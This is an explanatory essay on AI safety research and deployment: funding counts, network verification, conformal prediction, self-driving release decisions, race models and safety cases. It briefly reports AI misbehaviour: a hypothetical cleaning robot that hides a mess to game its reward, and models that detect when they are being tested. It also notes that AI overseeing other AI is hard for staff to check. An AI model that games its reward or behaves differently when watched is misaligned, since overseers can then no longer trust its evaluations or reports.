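The two counts define safety differently. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes any research on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few side effects, including work on robustness, explainability and bias. The LessWrong post counts work on frontier models and misaligned goals, and has a separate category for reliability. Its largest topics are interpretability and alignment training.

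Suppose a researcher publishes a paper on why a tumour detector does badly at rural hospitals. ETO would count it as safety research. The LessWrong classifier would probably file it under reliability. The McMaster team would have counted it only if its title contained certain words. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) would leave it out, because it covers general-purpose AI and excludes even self-driving cars. The rise to 8.3% is therefore good news for anyone worried about chatbots and agents, but it doesn't show that more people are studying X-ray software.

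Estimates of spending have the same problem. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* covers only work on risks from advanced AI, and cites an estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what charitable funders gave in 2025, adding up to roughly $540 million, and what they expect to give in 2026, adding up to roughly $1.8 billion. More than half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Many of the figures are guesses, some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and some pays for policy work and training instead of research.

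According to Casper and colleagues, investment in AI in 2026 is on track to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which would be more than $400 billion. That is over 200 times what the charities expect to give. The comparison is rough, because much of the $400 billion pays for buildings and computers, and the charity figure leaves out governments and companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that safety and reliability research is concentrated in a handful of AI companies, so the missing company spending could be large. A more useful figure would be how much developers spend testing each system before they sell it, but nobody seems to publish that.

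### Public money for safer machines

AI safety charities mostly fund work on frontier models. Research on machine learning in aircraft, cars and robots has depended more on government funding. In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Assured Autonomy. Its researchers looked for ways to show during design that a vehicle with learned components was safe, and to keep checking while it was in use.

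The US National Science Foundation (NSF) followed with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of about $20 million run with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Many of the researchers selected in 2023 and 2024 met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, at a workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur.

Many problems in AI safety remain unsolved, according to the workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025). Its participants found no single definition of safety, and they noted that testing lacks a good measure of coverage and that formal proof scales badly. They also argued for public funding because safety is hard to make money from, so companies give it lower priority. Academics who depend on public grants have an interest in making this argument, but it fits the case of the sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted before anyone published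 a large independent test.

France spent about €45 million on Confiance.ai, in which companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales worked on trustworthy industrial AI from 2021 to 2024. Britain's main research funder put £33 million into trustworthy autonomous systems from 2020. ARIA, a newer British agency for ambitious research, set aside £59 million for a programme on mathematical safety guarantees. In 2025, the AI Security Institute and its partners opened a £15 million fund for alignment research. Together with the NSF programme, these programmes total roughly $200 million over several years, about half of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

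Public research funding in the United States has also become less secure. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026, but a laboratory can't easily hire people for a five-year project when its funder might lose that much of its budget. Meanwhile, the Pentagon cut most of the staff who oversee weapon tests. Britain has added money, though its newest fund is for alignment rather than for vehicles or hospitals.

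### What engineers can prove about a network

Paper counts and funding measure the effort put into safety research, but a better measure of its progress is what engineers can guarantee now that they couldn't ten years ago.

Verification means proving that a network follows a rule for every input in a given range, instead of testing a sample. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit has two cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), too many for any computer to check one by one.

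Around 2016, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, then proved properties of 45 prototype networks for a drone collision-avoidance system, each with 300 units. Their program searches for an input that would violate a property. It lets some units temporarily have impossible values, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. If every branch of the search fails, no such input exists and the property holds. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

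The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same networks are now a standard problem in an annual competition for verification tools, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. In earlier rounds, the best tools settled nearly all of these checks. Newer tools calculate a range that each unit's value is guaranteed to stay within. If a ReLU's input is between −1 and 2, its output must be between 0 and 2. When the ranges for the network's outputs are too wide to prove the rule, the tool splits some units into their two cases and tries again.

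Eleven teams took part in 2026, compared with the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported for the year before. The problems for 2026 are described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and include these:

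| Network | Size | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 300 units | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Two small image transformers | 2 or 3 layers | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Object recognition for an indoor robot | 4 or 6 layers | The label stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | The label stays the same if one pixel changes, or several, or all of them |

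A problem can be included in the competition even if no tool has solved it. Some of the problems are also easier than they look. The designers of the two transformers (the type of network behind most chatbots) gave them few layers so that the tools would have a chance. These networks label only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, so even a successful proof would guarantee only that an inaccurate classifier is stable. A real robot's camera also shakes by far more than a hundredth of a millimetre.

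The rules for collision avoidance are more useful than the rules for pictures. The collision network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can define "far away" exactly. They can't define exactly what a pedestrian looks like in a picture, so they usually prove only that a small change to one picture doesn't change the network's answer, which doesn't show that the answer was right.

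One way around this is to put a second network in front that generates the pictures. A competition problem about aircraft taxiing generates them from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and angle and two for changes in its surroundings. A tool can then check every combination of these numbers in a given range. But the proof covers only pictures that the second network can generate. If that network never learned to generate a runway at night, the taxiing system could still fail at night.

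The tools can have bugs too. The organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and take away 150 for a wrong one, and they include problems with known answers to catch mistakes. These precautions are sensible because engineers who trust a false proof might skip the tests that would have found the failure.

In ten years, verification has gone from networks of a few dozen units to practical proofs about small control networks and limited proofs about modest image networks. Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem. One of the larger problems in the 2026 competition is VGG16, a network from 2014. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and Casper and colleagues write that current methods can't give strong assurances about how they behave.

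### Uncertainty when conditions change

Methods for measuring uncertainty don't have this problem with size. They depend instead on new cases resembling old ones.

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that modern image networks were overconfident, and corrected most of this by scaling each network's raw scores by one number, chosen using pictures kept out of training. Two years later Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested this and several other methods on increasingly distorted pictures. Confidence became less reliable under every method as the distortion grew, although combining several networks helped.

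Conformal prediction had offered a guarantee for networks of any size since before 2016. For each new picture, it returns a set of possible labels that includes the true one with probability at least 1 − α, as long as the picture comes from the same mix of cases as the examples used to calibrate the method. To calibrate it, an engineer takes n labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on and scores how badly the true label fits each one. The cut-off is score number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The set for a new picture contains every label that scores no worse than the cut-off.

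The guarantee is an average over all cases, which can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 2% of pictures are taken at night and the system is guaranteed to be right 99% of the time. If it is always right by day, it can meet the guarantee while being right on only half of the night pictures, because 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. Engineers can set a separate cut-off for night, but they have to know that night matters and have enough night pictures.

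Researchers have since extended the guarantee to some kinds of distribution shift. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct for a change in the mix of inputs by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new cases. This works if the right answer for each input has stayed the same and the engineer knows how the mix has changed.

In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a method that needs neither assumption. It adjusts the permitted error rate after every prediction:

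αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate used for prediction number t, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't. γ sets the size of each adjustment. After a miss, αₜ falls and the next sets get larger. Over time the actual error rate approaches the target, however the data change. With γ = 0.005, the error rate after 10,000 predictions is guaranteed to be within about two percentage points of the target.

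This is progress, but it requires the true answer soon after each prediction. A car that predicts where a cyclist will be in one second can check that prediction a second later, but a hospital may not learn for two years that its software missed a tumour. Two percentage points is also far larger than the one-in-a-billion failure rates of aviation, and the misses may cluster just after conditions change.

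In 2016, engineers could guarantee a system's average error rate if conditions stayed the same. In 2026, they can also guarantee it when conditions change, provided they can measure the change in advance or quickly detect it from the system's mistakes. They still can't guarantee it for an unfamiliar disease without quick feedback.

### Is AI speeding up the safety research?

AI already does some of this work. The McMaster team sorted papers by hand and ended up with 140, while a language model classified 55,794 for the LessWrong post. The NSF workshop's participants hoped that language models could also help write requirements, generate proofs and invent test scenarios. Proofs suit AI especially well because a separate program can check them, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

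But much of the missing evidence takes time to collect or depends on human decisions. A language model can't shorten the two years of follow-up in the Swedish breast-screening trial, or decide how much risk the public should accept.

AI also speeds up the development that safety researchers are trying to keep up with, and creates new problems for them. Casper and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, which may make it hard for staff to check the oversight. Models can now often detect that they are being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI helps safety research more than it helps development, so there is no good evidence yet that AI is closing the gap.

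Faster research would also not help with failures that engineers already know how to prevent. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Engineers could also have solved the braking conflict in Uber's test car in Tempe without a new scientific method.

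## When does waiting for more research save lives, and when does it cost them?

Each extra year of testing a self-driving car leads to more deaths if the car is safer than the average driver, and prevents deaths if it is more dangerous. Regulators usually have to decide before anyone knows which is true. Researchers at RAND quantified this problem in two studies, from 2016 and 2017, that seem to reach opposite conclusions.

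### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Let R be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving a mile without a death is 1 − R, and the chance of n such miles in a row is (1 − R)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the true rate is below R, n has to be so large that cars with a rate of R would have only a 1 − C chance of getting that far:

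(1 − R)ⁿ = 1 − C

When R is tiny, ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R, so taking logarithms gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher (−ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

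The test requires the fewest miles, 275 million, if no one dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Most cars 20% safer than human drivers would still fail the 275-million-mile test, because such a car would cause an average of 2.4 deaths over that distance and have only a 9% chance of causing none.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles it takes to measure a rate or prove an improvement, and did the same for injuries and crashes (all at 95% confidence):

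| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with none, to show the rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that cars are 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows for a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. Smaller improvements are much harder to prove. Proving that a car is 5% better would take 215 billion miles of driving, or nearly 10,000 years with 100 cars.

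Showing that self-driving cars cause fewer injuries takes far fewer miles than showing that they cause fewer deaths, which is why Waymo has strong evidence on injuries and little on deaths. The number of miles needed also depends on how safely people drive, and is lower in countries with worse drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* reports that the US death rate was about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, 224 million miles without a death would be enough to show that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

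Safety engineers still argue about the 2016 study. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, called it dated on an engineers' mailing list. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that any change to the software or to where the cars drive might invalidate the miles driven before it, and that companies can choose a human baseline that makes their cars look good. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the arithmetic is not dated, and that aerospace researchers had published similar results almost 25 years earlier. Ladkin is right about the arithmetic, but the issues Koopman raises make the problem worse, because a small fleet that gets new software every month will never drive 275 million miles on one version.

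Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that a fleet of 10,000 cars would need only six weeks to drive enough miles to test their safety, and wrote that widespread deployment "will be the true test". But that many cars would already be on the road before the evidence was in. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios, and pilot projects in which companies, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. They also wanted regulators to plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence comes in. They thought some uncertainty would remain at release even with these measures.

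### What if the cars are known to be a little safer?

In 2017 Kalra and David Groves compared releasing self-driving cars to consumers when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. *The Enemy of Good* reports that in the long run, waiting didn't lead to fewer deaths under any of the conditions they tried. At best the totals were similar, and in the worst case waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

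RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until the cars do 80% of US driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

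Most of the difference probably comes from the years after 2040, when the cars are equally safe in both scenarios but far more people have one in the first. In the early years, there are too few self-driving cars to save many people. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* describes a similar pattern, with thousands of lives saved in the first 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The number of lives lost by waiting therefore depends a lot on how slowly people replace their cars. If nearly perfect robotaxis could take over most driving within ten years of their release, waiting for them would lead to far fewer extra deaths.

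The other important assumption is that the cars improve. If they stayed 10% safer than people for 50 years, early release would save roughly a tenth as many lives. Kalra and Groves expect improvement to depend on wide use, because more cars encounter more situations, and *The Enemy of Good* says rapid improvement is implausible without it. Waymo's record is some evidence against this, because its cars improved even though the fleet has driven, in total, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year, but that improvement took more than a decade.

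Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user supplies the assumptions about adoption, travel and safety, and the model calculates the resulting deaths, so none of these numbers is a forecast. At the time, Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.

To apply the second study, a regulator would have to know that a car was 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, proving this for deaths takes about 51 billion miles, or more than 2,300 years with 100 test cars. In 2017 Kalra, who worked on both studies, asked how anyone could know that a car had reached a given level of safety before it was in wide use, and she had no answer yet. She also thought the best time to release a car was probably when its safety was somewhere between slightly better than average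 and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry.

*The Enemy of Good* therefore argues strongly against demanding near-perfection from a car that is already known to be somewhat safer. It applies much less to a car whose safety is unknown, which is often the kind companies have when they ask for permission.

People still apply the lives-lost argument more broadly than this. In late 2025 Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, compared Waymo's results after about 100 million miles to a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) objects that the trends can't be trusted without billions of miles of data. That is a good objection when it comes to deaths, though Slotkin has a good case for injuries in the cities where Waymo drives. His comparison is also weakened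 by the fact that a car's software, unlike a drug, changes after the trial.

Zipper (2026) questions the idea that rules slowing down robotaxis are in effect killing people. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) made the related objection that promoters of self-driving cars neglect other ways of preventing road deaths. They also doubted that the 1.25 million people killed on the world's roads each year should count as lives the cars could save, since many die in countries whose roads the cars can't handle. A city can build safer crossings without waiting for either kind of RAND study. The lives at stake are therefore fewer than the total number of road deaths, though this doesn't refute the case for early release, since a city can build the crossings and allow the cars too.

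### When nobody knows whether the car is safer

In an invented example, human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and regulators have to guess whether a self-driving system would be safer. The system could take over 20% of all driving for five years. There is a 60% chance that it is 10% safer than people and a 40% chance that it is 10% more dangerous.

In that share of the driving, people would cause 8,000 deaths a year. The system has a 60% chance of lowering this by 800 a year and a 40% chance of raising it by 800, a change of 4,000 over five years either way. The expected saving is 0.6 × 4,000 − 0.4 × 4,000 = 800 lives. If officials can take the system off the road after one bad year, the bad case adds only 800 deaths, and the expected saving rises to 0.6 × 4,000 − 0.4 × 800 = 2,080 lives. The power to stop therefore saves an expected 1,280 more lives, which is more than the 800 expected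 from releasing the system without it.

The same arithmetic works for more cautious policies:

| Policy | Lives saved if safer | Lives saved if more dangerous | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, no halt | 4,000 | −4,000 | 800 |
| Full release, halt after one bad year | 4,000 | −800 | 2,080 |
| 2% of driving for a year, then full release or halt | 3,280 | −80 | 1,936 |
| Wait one year for a certain answer from research | 3,200 | 0 | 1,920 |
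| Wait two years for it | 2,400 | 0 | 1,440 |
| Wait three years for it | 1,600 | 0 | 960 |

If officials would not halt the system after a bad year, waiting even three years to learn whether it is safer is better than releasing it now. If they would, release is worthwhile in expectation whenever the chance that the system is safer is above one in six. This very permissive rule depends entirely on officials noticing a bad year and acting on it.

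If the system did 20% of all driving, officials would notice 800 extra deaths a year, because random variation in a yearly total of 8,000 is only about 90 (the square root of the total). In a small pilot, the difference would be much harder to detect. If the system did 0.1% of all driving, human drivers would have caused 40 deaths over the same distance. Officials would be looking for a difference of 4 deaths, against random variation of about 6. If they judged the system by whether it caused more or fewer than 40 deaths, they would be wrong about one time in four.

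If the pilot covers 2% of driving, the difference is 80 deaths, which is large enough to detect against random variation of about 28. This larger pilot is expected to save 144 fewer lives than immediate full release, but in the bad case it causes 80 extra deaths instead of 800. That looks like a good trade, especially if 800 extra deaths would cause the backlash that Kalra warned about and prevent the better systems that might have come later.

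Real officials would also count injuries. American drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, so even the 0.1% pilot would produce about 2,800 injuries a year. A 10% difference would be about 280 injuries, well above the random variation of about 53. Counting injuries is a good shortcut if a system's fatal crashes resemble its minor ones, but it would miss a car that handles city traffic well and drives into a stationary lorry once every 50 million miles.

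### Races, irreversible harm and learning from use

In the example, one official decides for everybody, but in practice companies and countries decide separately, and each may hurry because the others might. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

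Suppose that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning goes up, which is worth es/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs 1/n. The teams stop cutting when these are equal:

s = μ / (en)

If the result is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, s is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and they are half as hostile to each other, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

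Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. When the two hostile teams know their own skill, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A leading team can be careful if it knows its rival is far behind, but it will cut back on safety to stay ahead if it knows its rival is close.

The model explains why companies may not wait even when all of them would prefer to, and why merging teams or building trust can help. Its main weakness is that it assumes the winner takes everything and precautions only slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, a commenter argued that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. This objection is a good one for cars and hospital software, where a second supplier can do well and an unsafe product can ruin its maker, as happened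 with Cruise, but it is weaker for dangers that appear only after the contract has been signed.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, leave out the race and ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that it might be unable to give up. Their economy has many sectors, each using an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some sectors will be stuck with it. A sector should switch to the new technology when

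gain from using it now > p × λ × η × L

Here p is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which the harm would become apparent, η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and L is the total future loss if it couldn't.

As time passes without a disaster, p falls. If p starts at 40% and a harmful technology would take five years on average to cause a disaster, then five years without one lower p to about 20%. So the best policy is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and extend it to others as confidence grows, slowly at first and faster later. If a sector could always switch back, η would be zero, and the sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one. The halt in the road example is valuable for the same reason.

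Acemoglu and Lensman also found that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it is improving faster. In their model, a more capable technology does more damage if it is harmful, and when the future gains are very large, a short delay loses only a small part of them. Companies adopt the technology too quickly because some of the harm falls on others. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes aren't feasible, a government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

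This is a respectable argument for keeping high-stakes domains until last, but it rests on two assumptions that don't always hold. The first is that damage grows with capability. That is plausible for a system that can write cyberattacks, but a more capable tumour detector should make fewer mistakes. The second is that society learns about the harm at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so holding back adoption doesn't slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity and think that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic shows that it fits road deaths badly, because evidence there accumulates in proportion to the miles driven.

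Gans (2024) studies the same question of how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, and considers what happens if regulators learn about those harms from real-world use. Early adoption then has an added benefit, because regulators can discover and respond to harms sooner. That generally favours faster adoption, and more so when it can be reversed. The main objection is that regulators learn only about harms that somebody notices and reports. A crash usually gets reported, but a missed case of sepsis may not be. Learning from use also means that some people get hurt, and they have rarely agreed to take that risk.

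### Who has to prove what?

Often there isn't enough evidence to calculate whether waiting would save lives, and a government needs a default. The best-known cautious default is the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists and campaigners wrote a stronger version at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new activity.

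The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can make a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they come up. He also argues that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, the best outcomes will never happen.

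American law requires drug companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it lets carmakers certify their own cars, and the government steps in if the cars turn out to be defective. The Food and Drug Administration held back thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, which spared most American families a drug that harmed more than 10,000 babies elsewhere. But it also made American heart patients wait years longer than Europeans for some beta blockers.

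The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid both releasing a technology and withholding it, because both choices carry risks. With self-driving cars, for example, a regulator who demanded statistical proof about deaths before release would never get it, because only release produces enough miles of driving to provide that proof.

Permissionless innovation, which relies on fixing problems as they come up, works badly when harms are slow or hard to see. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* argues that a pause in AI would delay its benefits and that people should base their fears on more than speculation, but it also cites Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and Freon. Lead poisoned people and Freon damaged the ozone layer, and governments eventually banned both. Health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but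 it took 50 years to agree that there was a problem, and companies went on selling it for most of the century.

Thierer would rather rely on the courts after harm has happened than require permission beforehand. But companies that fear lawsuits enough may also hold back useful products, even without a regulator telling them to. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

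Neither deploying quickly nor waiting for more research suits every high-stakes use, and it would be odd to apply the same default to a navigation program and a system that selects targets.

### When to hurry and when to wait

In the road example, the number of lives saved depends most on how easily the deployment can be reversed. If officials took three years to halt it instead of one, the expected saving would fall from 2,080 lives to 1,440. Software is sometimes easy to withdraw, as when Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. Withdrawal is much harder once a hospital has let its radiologists go, or an army has sent its drones to a front where the enemy can capture and copy them. A halt also requires someone with the authority to order it and a failure rate, set in advance, at which they must do so.

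Being able to halt a deployed AI system is useless if nobody can see the harm it causes, so the case for speed is stronger when errors are frequent, obvious and quick to appear. Hegseth's argument for accepting more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in battle works best for errors of this kind. Errors that look like ordinary bad luck, such as an overlooked patient, are a reason to test longer before release.

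It also matters who gets hurt. A dying patient may reasonably accept an untested treatment that could save her, but a pedestrian hasn't agreed to help test somebody else's taxi. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 a year to about 22,500, but total road deaths would still be lower than today's figure of some 40,000. People who can't afford the taxis would be in much more danger. Koopman proposes separate minimum requirements, such as no worse overall than human drivers and no large increase in risk for any one group of road users, and says that once a system meets them all, nobody should hold it back until it is perfect. These requirements are more useful than a single total, though regulators would struggle to measure deaths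 in each small group when they can barely measure them overall.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) observes that people treat deaths caused by a computer differently from deaths caused by a human driver, and expects this to change with experience. Treating them differently is partly reasonable if the machine shifts danger onto people who get nothing in return, but it is a poor reason for delay if the people who already faced the danger become safer.

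How useful a delay is depends on what researchers would do with the time. Tests on a closed track would have been enough to find Uber's braking conflict. When failures appear only in use, researchers will learn more from a limited, closely monitored release than from another year in the laboratory. A regulator who asks for a year's delay should be able to say which experiments researchers would run during that year.

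## How have researchers and developers responded to the pressure?

Researchers who want a government to wait before deploying AI need to know what they would learn during the delay. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) explain in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that this research should examine whether a system meets its specification, whether the specification was right, whether attackers can tamper with the system, and whether people can still correct it once it is running.

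More than 8,000 people signed the letter, which was easy to do because it didn't ask anyone to delay a product. Elon Musk, who signed it, gave the institute $10 million, and the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research groups that year.

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper described five problems specific enough for a student to start work on, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover up a mess because its reward depends on not seeing any. Its owner can't check every room. The robot might also experiment with a wet mop on an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory (distribution shift).

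These two documents had a lasting influence on research. A later agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), presents many of its research directions as ways to pursue the priorities that Russell and colleagues set. Safety papers have since grown to about 8% of papers at leading machine learning conferences, though ChatGPT may have contributed more to that growth than any agenda.

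The research agendas had much less influence on deployment. Hundreds of hospitals began using Epic's sepsis model after 2018, when distribution shift was already a well-known problem, and nothing obliged them to wait for a solution. Researchers who write agendas also stand to benefit from more research funding, and some later had an interest in deployment too, including Amodei and Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, which sells the kind of system they had said needed more study.

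### Making companies argue for safety first

Assurance standards are meant to connect safety research to the decision to release. Phil Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary standard published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. A company that follows it must write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and keep taking measurements on the road that could prove it wrong. UL 4600 lists hazards and design questions that the safety case must address, but it sets no pass mark, such as a number of miles driven.

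Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, based its launch on a safety case. In April 2025 it declared the case complete and began driverless deliveries in Texas. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorries' manufacturer, although Aurora maintained that its safety case showed this was unnecessary.

UL 4600 covers a whole vehicle, while *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for the learned component inside a machine. Engineers decide what the safety case should cover, write safety requirements for the component, collect data, train the network, test it on data that did not influence training, and then test it inside the whole machine. Each of these six stages produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. *Assessing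 Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the method is for offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before use. A system that keeps learning during use would need more than this method.

### A safety case for an emergency brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for SMIRK, a small pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They published the safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

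The main claim is that the car brakes if it is about to hit a pedestrian, and only then. This has to hold only in a very narrow operational domain: a rural single-lane road on a clear day, with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something else. Unneeded hard braking can also kill, and the driver cannot prevent it.

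The design follows from these hazards. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. A second network then rejects pictures unlike those in the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

Each hazard became a set of requirements with numbers. Borg and colleagues tested them on 208,884 pictures that the networks hadn't trained on:

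| Requirement | Limit | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per picture, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first row can't reach 100%, because about 4% of the pictures had no pedestrian in them.)

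Without the filter, the network gave twice the allowed number of false alarms. The filter solved that problem but also rejected real people, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Since 3.2% is still well under 7%, the trade-off was reasonable under the team's rules.

Finally, the team tested the whole car. From 2,430 possible combinations of factors such as speed, distance and angle, they chose 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. The car braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of a fast car. The car also ignored cones, cubes, pyramids and spheres in 13 further scenarios. According to the independent check of the network, it met every requirement.

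A sceptical reader can find three weaknesses in this case. One is that the written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss, but the last row of the table uses a limit of 3%. This may be just a writing error, but the system scored 2.3% with the filter on, so it passes only if 3% is the correct limit.

The average miss rate also doesn't show which pedestrians the system missed. The filter added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were pictures of men. With the filter on, the system missed 3.8% of men and 0.1% of women. Borg and colleagues had deliberately included a larger share of women than there are among pedestrians killed in Sweden, to avoid a bias against them. The system is required to detect pedestrians whatever they look like, but the requirement sets no numerical limit, so this difference doesn't violate it. The simulator has only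 a handful of human figures, and one man's clothes may explain the whole difference.

The third weakness, as Borg and colleagues acknowledge, is the simulator. Its roads contain only what somebody has added, so the case includes no evidence about dogs or windblown bags.

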